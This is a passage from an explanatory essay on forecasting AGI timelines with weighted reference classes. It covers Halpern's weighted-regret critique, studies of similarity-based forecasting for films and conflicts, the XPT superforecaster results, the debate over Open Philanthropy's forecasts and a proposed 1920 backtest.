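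She can't set that weight as if it were still 1956, because nobody could have proposed the class then. She also shouldn't give the trend credit for fitting the data since 2019 in which METR found it. Results that came after METR published the trend in 2025 are a fair test, and task lengths have since grown at least as fast as it implied. But those results support only a prediction about task lengths. No result so far has tested whether AGI follows once the tasks are long enough.

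Years without AGI will be much stronger evidence against the new class than they have been against the old ones. If 2036 ends without AGI, a new class that gave AGI a 60% chance will have assigned that outcome 40%, compared with 97% for the two older rules together. Those ten years would count against the new class by 2.4 to 1, more than the 1.5 to 1 that separates the older rules after 64 years. If the new class started with half the weight, it would fall to 29%.

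### What a single probability leaves out

After revising her weights, the forecaster averages the rules into one probability. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, the report's other reviewer, objected to the averaging. He said the estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but he did not think a single number was the right goal.

Halpern compares a coin that we know is fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Both get a 50% chance of heads, so the number doesn't show how much less we know about the second coin. Merging the rules has the same problem, because a forecast of 8% might mean that every rule gives about 8%, or that some give 1% and others 20%. Davidson's range from 1% to 18% restores some of this information, but Halpern points out that Davidson never says how confident he is that the range is right. Davidson has described the criticisms by Halpern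 and by Hájek and Strasser similarly, as objections to overly precise numbers and to using one probability measure where several are needed.

Halpern also worried that the rules leave out relevant factors. He suspected that ten smart people would think of more than Davidson had, such as a government hostile to AI research, or a country attacking another to stop it from reaching AGI first. If AGI needs several breakthroughs in sequence, the probability of AGI also has to change after each one. Averaging more rules of the same kind would not cover these possibilities.

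His alternative, called minimizing weighted regret, keeps the rules separate. The forecaster still gives each rule a weight and revises the weights as evidence comes in. To make a decision, she works out each action's expected regret under each rule, where regret is how much worse the action turns out than the best one available. She multiplies each expected regret by the rule's weight and picks the action whose largest result is smallest. Halpern developed the method with Samantha Leung. As the evidence concentrates the weight on one rule, the method comes to recommend the same actions as maximizing expected value.

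Davidson worked out an example in his reply. Somebody has to decide whether to invest in AI safety research, and the payoffs are as follows:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Five forecasts have equal weights. AGI is far away in four of them and near in the fifth. Investing has an expected value of 3/5 and not investing has an expected value of 1, so someone who maximizes expected value doesn't invest. Investing has a regret of 1 if AGI is far away, and not investing has a regret of 2 if it is near. With equal weights, not investing has the larger worst-case regret, so someone who minimizes weighted regret invests.

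The two methods disagree because expected value adds up the support for each outcome, whereas weighted regret depends only on the worst result. That makes weighted regret more cautious, but also sensitive to how the forecaster divides up her forecasts. If she merged the four forecasts of a distant AGI into one and gave it their combined weight of 80%, the weighted regret would be 0.8 from investing and 0.4 from not investing. She would no longer invest, although nothing about AGI had changed. This is a serious difficulty for reference classes, because there is no settled way to decide whether two versions of the growth-mode forecast are one class or two.

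Davidson accepted that merging the rules is a real option for people who want to maximize expected value. He said he had wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis. Comparing the two methods properly would have been a much more ambitious project, because he would have had to list the actions people might take to prepare for AGI and estimate how good each would be for each possible arrival date. He also agreed that the report had probably missed some considerations, and that people should treat it as one perspective on when AGI will arrive.

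## Testing whether weighted reference classes predict well

A forecaster who follows every step so far may still not know whether the resulting forecast is any good. One way to find out is to compare old forecasts of the same kind with what happened. That isn't possible for AGI yet, but researchers have tried weighted comparisons on films, company profits and pay disputes, and some forecasts people made about AI in 2022 can now be checked.

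### Weighting past cases by similarity

Suppose a studio wants to predict what a new film will earn. Three earlier films took $200 million, $50 million and $20 million, and viewers rate their similarity to the new one at 8, 5 and 2 out of 10. Weighting each film's revenue by its similarity gives (8 × 200 + 5 × 50 + 2 × 20) / 15, or $126 million. A plain average would give $90 million.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) calls this similarity-based forecasting and reports that it predicted film revenues better than regression models did. *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes how ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each of 19 widely released films, including its plot and stars, and judged in an online survey how similar it was to earlier films. The similarity-weighted averages were on average twice as accurate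 as forecasts from expert opinion and standard regression, and were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

Nineteen films is a small sample, but the gain is strikingly large given that the raters were not experts. One reason may be that the industry normally uses so little history. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the head of a major studio said he typically used one comparable film for a forecast and had never used more than two.

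Similarly, Lovallo and colleagues found that private-equity investors made better forecasts with a reference class of past deals than with a few analogies they happened to know. McKinsey Quarterly describes an exercise at a private-equity firm where a team first used its own plan to forecast the return on a current investment. The median forecast was about 50%. The team then filled in a table of similar investments and saw that its forecast was more than double their average return. This gap is a good reason to suspect that the forecast was optimistic, but only the eventual return could show which figure was closer.

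With thousands of past cases, researchers can use the data to choose the class. *Forecasting Earnings Using k Nearest Neighbor Matching* (2021) predicts a company's profits from what happened next at the companies that most resembled it. On data from 1978 to 2018, its average error one year ahead was about 27% smaller than that of a popular regression model. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) picks a separate peer group for each company and judges groups by how closely the spread of sales they predict matches the actual spread. Tests like these would settle most disputes about which class to admit for AGI if there were a few hundred past arrivals to test against.

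A similarity-weighted average also always falls between the lowest and highest past cases, so it can't predict that a film will earn more than every film it is compared with. This limit matters little for films but a great deal for AGI.

### Analogies for conflicts

Conflicts are closer to AGI in that nobody agrees what the right comparison is. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. The experts had to choose what happened from a list of three to six outcomes. Some used only their judgment. Others first listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which listed outcome it matched. The researchers then took the outcome of the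 most similar case as the forecast.

| Basis of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Outcome of the most similar analogy | 46% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 42% |
| All analogies combined, in four different ways | 39–40% |
| Most similar analogy, from experts who had two or more and knew the closest one first-hand | 60% |

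The analogies helped overall, but their effect varied a lot between disputes. Accuracy rose from 50% to 92% in the dam dispute but fell from 73% to 57% in the nurses' dispute. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

Some of the advantage also comes from how Green and Armstrong sorted the answers. In 44 cases, an expert who was supposed to use analogies could not think of any, and the researchers counted the expert's forecast as unaided judgment. Counting those forecasts toward the analogy method instead lowers its accuracy to about 42%. The experts were volunteers, and the researchers did not assign them to the methods at random.

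The row for combining all the analogies is the most awkward one for anyone weighting reference classes. All four ways of combining them did worse than using only the closest one, even though three of the four used the similarity ratings. The film results would lead one to expect the opposite. With only eight conflicts, the difference of six or seven percentage points could easily be chance, but there is also a plausible reason for it. A filmgoer can compare a new film with dozens of others, so the errors in the ratings tend to cancel. Most of these experts had only one to three analogies, and the second and third were often much weaker than the first.

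In 22 cases, experts made forecasts that went against their own analogies. They were right 25% of the time, but would have been right 45% of the time if they had followed the closest analogy. That favours sticking to weights once they have been set. However, the best forecasts of these conflicts came from students who acted out the parts of the people involved, which is about as close to an inside view as a forecaster can get.

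Weighted cases don't always predict better in other settings, either. Green and Armstrong mention an earlier trial in which a structured comparison with past sales promotions predicted the sales of two products no better than an experienced buyer did.

### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have far larger samples. In a 2019 tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, a typical question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile within about three months. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which gives at least a rough base rate.

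Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) asked whether people who reason like the second forecaster do better, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. They trained a program to estimate the chance that an explanation used a comparison class, based on its wording. They applied it to 27,507 explanations by 485 people from the 2019 tournament, and to 69,263 by members of the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in IARPA's tournaments between 2010 and 2015.

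People who used comparison classes more often were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18 in the first group and 0.32 in the second. These correlations correspond to about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy. In the second group, no other measured feature of the explanations correlated more strongly with accuracy. Longer explanations also correlated with accuracy and were more likely to contain a comparison class, but length alone was a weaker predictor.

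An earlier analysis relied on forecasters ticking a box to report that they had used a comparison class. Karvetski and colleagues found that the ticks predicted accuracy less than half as well as the program's reading of the text (0.15 against 0.33), and that the two measures agreed poorly. People evidently don't report very reliably whether they took an outside view, which fits Kokotajlo's complaint that they use the term too loosely.

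A correlation can't show that using comparison classes makes forecasts more accurate, because careful people may both use them and be right for other reasons. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to a short training course that covered comparison classes, and the trained forecasters were more accurate. But the course also taught people to average several estimates and to guard against overconfidence. Among explanations of equal length, training raised the program's estimated probability that a comparison class was present by only about two percentage points, so most of the benefit may have come from the rest of the course.

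### From three months to several decades

Questions in the 2019 tournament stayed open for 97 days on average. The end of 2036 is about 38 times as far away, and the end of the century nearly 280 times. A base rate for missile launches only has to stay accurate for a season, while one for scientific goals has to stay accurate for decades in which the number of researchers, their tools and possibly the nature of research will all change.

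The longer horizon also removes the feedback that lets a studio correct its weights before the next film.

These experiments mostly tested a different kind of weighting, too. The filmgoers weighted films against other films, all measured in dollars of revenue, and people can judge similarity between films fairly well. Someone forecasting AGI has to weight mathematical conjectures against growth modes, and skill at comparing films doesn't help with that. The experiments do show that people who look for comparable cases tend to predict better than people who don't, and that several cases are usually better than one if they are all reasonably close. That supports using reference classes for AGI, but it gives no reason to prefer a 40% weight on economic history to a 10% weight.

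### What superforecasters expected in 2022

If the habit of using comparison classes carries over to AI, the people who have it should forecast AI well. They had a chance to do so in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on various global risks made forecasts, argued in teams and revised over four months. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed. Another asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, which the organisers defined as a single system passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians.

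| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, so their column shows little more than the views of five people.

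In the teams' written reasons, forecasters who expected AGI late said that larger models might stop improving without new breakthroughs, that training data might run out, and that a system good at many separate tasks might still not generalise. Some compared AI with driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem had taken perhaps 10% of the work. One team weighed the impressive models of the previous year or two against some 75 years of repeatedly over-optimistic predictions. Others cited Ray Kurzweil's missed predictions. Forecasters also listed war, regulation and economic slumps as possible obstacles, and one suggested that we might live in a simulation whose operators would not let us build AGI. Those who expected AGI sooner pointed to the pace of recent progress and to Gato, a DeepMind system that could already do many unrelated tasks.

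The superforecasters used an outside view, but based it mostly on past predictions about AI. Their central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 75%, and Davidson's was 20%. One team quoted his results, but his reference classes seem to have had little influence, so their forecasts aren't a clean test of his method.

The forecasts were also unstable. In a survey just after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally deep transformation. Those who had forecast Bostrom's verdict had given it a 21% chance by 2050. The different definitions might explain that gap, but not the experts' answers about economic growth. They gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so before 2100. Hadshar notes that there was little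 evidence on how well superforecasters predict over such long periods or on technical subjects like AI.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

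| Result | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected much slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters, who had the best general record, were further off. But both groups were far too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so forecasters are not always too cautious about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

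Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. On the Mathematical Olympiad, a forecast of no change would have been wrong. To use these rules for AGI, a forecaster would therefore have to decide whether AGI is more like an unlikely event or the next point on a trend, which is the same dispute about reference classes. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual.

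To see how far these results should move a forecast of AGI, suppose that in 2022 a forecaster averaged the superforecasters' 1% and the AI experts' 9% for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030, giving 5%. If the four AI results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But largely the same advances in language models produced all four, so they should count for little more than a single result, perhaps 3 to 1. Revising the equal weights by that ratio raises the forecast to 7%. Even a ratio of 65 to 1 would raise it only to just under 9%.

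This calculation also assumes that whoever is right about benchmarks will be right about AGI. The tournament offers no support for that kind of assumption, since the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100.

More results will come in 2030, when the first Bostrom question resolves. Forecasts that resolve sooner would help, and in November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month, LEAP puts questions about AI to 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Repeated forecasts by the same people show who was right and who changed their mind, and when. They would be even more useful for testing weighted reference classes if panel members recorded which comparisons they relied on.

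### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

Open Philanthropy published both Davidson's report and Cotra's model, and it gave away large sums based on its views about AI. In 2025, its critics and people who knew its work from the inside argued publicly about whether its late forecasts for AGI came from a flawed method.

Yudkowsky had attacked Cotra's model years earlier. He thought its premises were plainly false, since the computing power of brains is a poor guide to what AI needs, and that admitting ignorance would have been better than publishing a detailed wrong answer. If he had to name the direction of the error, he said, her dates were too late. The critics also suspected that the organisation encouraged agreement. They complained that its contest for arguments that might change its mind awarded the prizes to entries arguing for later dates and lower risk.

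The defenders replied that the funder had never based its funding on the median forecast. Many of its staff thought AI might well arrive within 20 or 30 years, and they aimed much of their funding at that possibility because they thought money could do the most good there. They also asked what better method had been available. Cotra's 2020 model projected that developers would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Two years later, the tournament's superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 to cost $300 million. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, had given an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. That was half of Yudkowsky's 16%, but more than three times the superforecasters' figure.

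They also pointed out that early dates can be wrong. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, which is hard to reconcile with simply not knowing when AI might do this.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. One critic asked whether it is a mistake to rely heavily on an argument that is somewhat crazy in absolute terms, even if it is the best one available. A defender replied by asking what the alternative was. The defenders seem right that a funder has to act on some view of the date. But that need doesn't make the estimate reliable, so a forecaster can use the best available model while giving it only part of the weight and spreading the rest over much earlier and much later dates.

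In his 2026 reassessment of Cotra's model, Scott Alexander found its premises largely correct and its conclusion about twenty years too late. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about the premises but agrees that the forecast was too late. Because AGI has not arrived, the twenty years are measured against what forecasters now expect. Cotra's model was an inside view, but reference classes do no better by this measure, since Davidson's reference-class forecast gave later dates than hers.

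### What the years to 2026 can test

At the end of 2020, Davidson's calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300 implied a 98.4% chance that the next six years would pass without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the rule will have passed its only test. Someone who then gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in those years assigned 80% to the same outcome, so the result would favour the rule by 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence for late dates.

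The next ten years will be a much harder test. Ten more years without AGI would count against the task-length trend, even on the cautious reading that gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2036. If AGI arrives by then, that reading will have given it about 13 times the 4.6% probability from Davidson's central inputs.

Until then, nothing can count for or against his rule, because it ignores everything short of AGI. So a lack of failures doesn't show that the rule predicts well, though some people will see it as robustness.

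Forecasters who use reference classes that imply a late date for AGI are easier to test, because most of them also have expectations about the next few years. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought AGI was a century away because technology usually advances slowly, and for the same reason gave AI a 2% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025. The gold medal counts against her belief about the pace of technology, though it doesn't refute her date for AGI. If she had instead predicted that AI would soon win medals but that AGI would still take a century for some reason unrelated to the pace of progress, the same result wouldn't count against her date. A forecaster who gives weight to a late class should therefore write down what she expects AI to do in the next two or three years if that class is a good guide, so that she can't reinterpret her view afterwards to fit whatever happened.

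### A backtest from 1920

The historical classes can be tested before AGI arrives. Davidson suggested listing technologies that people in, say, 1920 expected to matter a great deal, and counting how many have since arrived. He did not run this test, and nobody seems to have published one since.

His formula shows what to look for. If serious work on a technology began in 1920, the chance that it arrived by 2020 depends on the first-trial probability in this way:

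| First-trial probability | Chance of arrival within 100 years | Expected arrivals out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 1/300 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 1/100 | 50% | 10.1 |
| 1/50 | 67% | 13.4 |

Even a short list would be very informative. If only two of twenty technologies had arrived, and their arrivals were independent, the result would favour 1/1000 over 1/100 by more than 1,000 to 1. If ten had arrived, it would favour 1/100 just as strongly. Seventy years without AGI favour 1/1000 by only 1.6 to 1.

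The technologies' fates would not be fully independent. Cheap electricity, two world wars and the computer affected nearly all of them, so twenty technologies might amount to only five or six independent cases. Drawing up the list is a larger difficulty. Someone working from memory today would think of television and space rockets, and might well forget failures such as controlling the weather or sending electric power through the air. The names would have to come from magazines, lectures and patent records of the time, and ideally the person collecting them would not also decide which technologies arrived. Somebody would also have to judge which ones had a serious field behind them in 1920, because Davidson's estimate applies only to goals that scientists were working on.

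With a longer list, the same exercise could also test the weights. For each technology, researchers could record what several classes would have implied in 1920: how often that field had reached its goals, how long comparable inventions had taken, and where any measurable trend was heading. They could then find the weights that best predict half of the technologies and test whether those weights predict the other half better than equal weights do. The trend, which is the class that AGI forecasts now depend on most, would be the hardest to reconstruct, since few people in 1920 were measuring anything as closely as METR measures AI.
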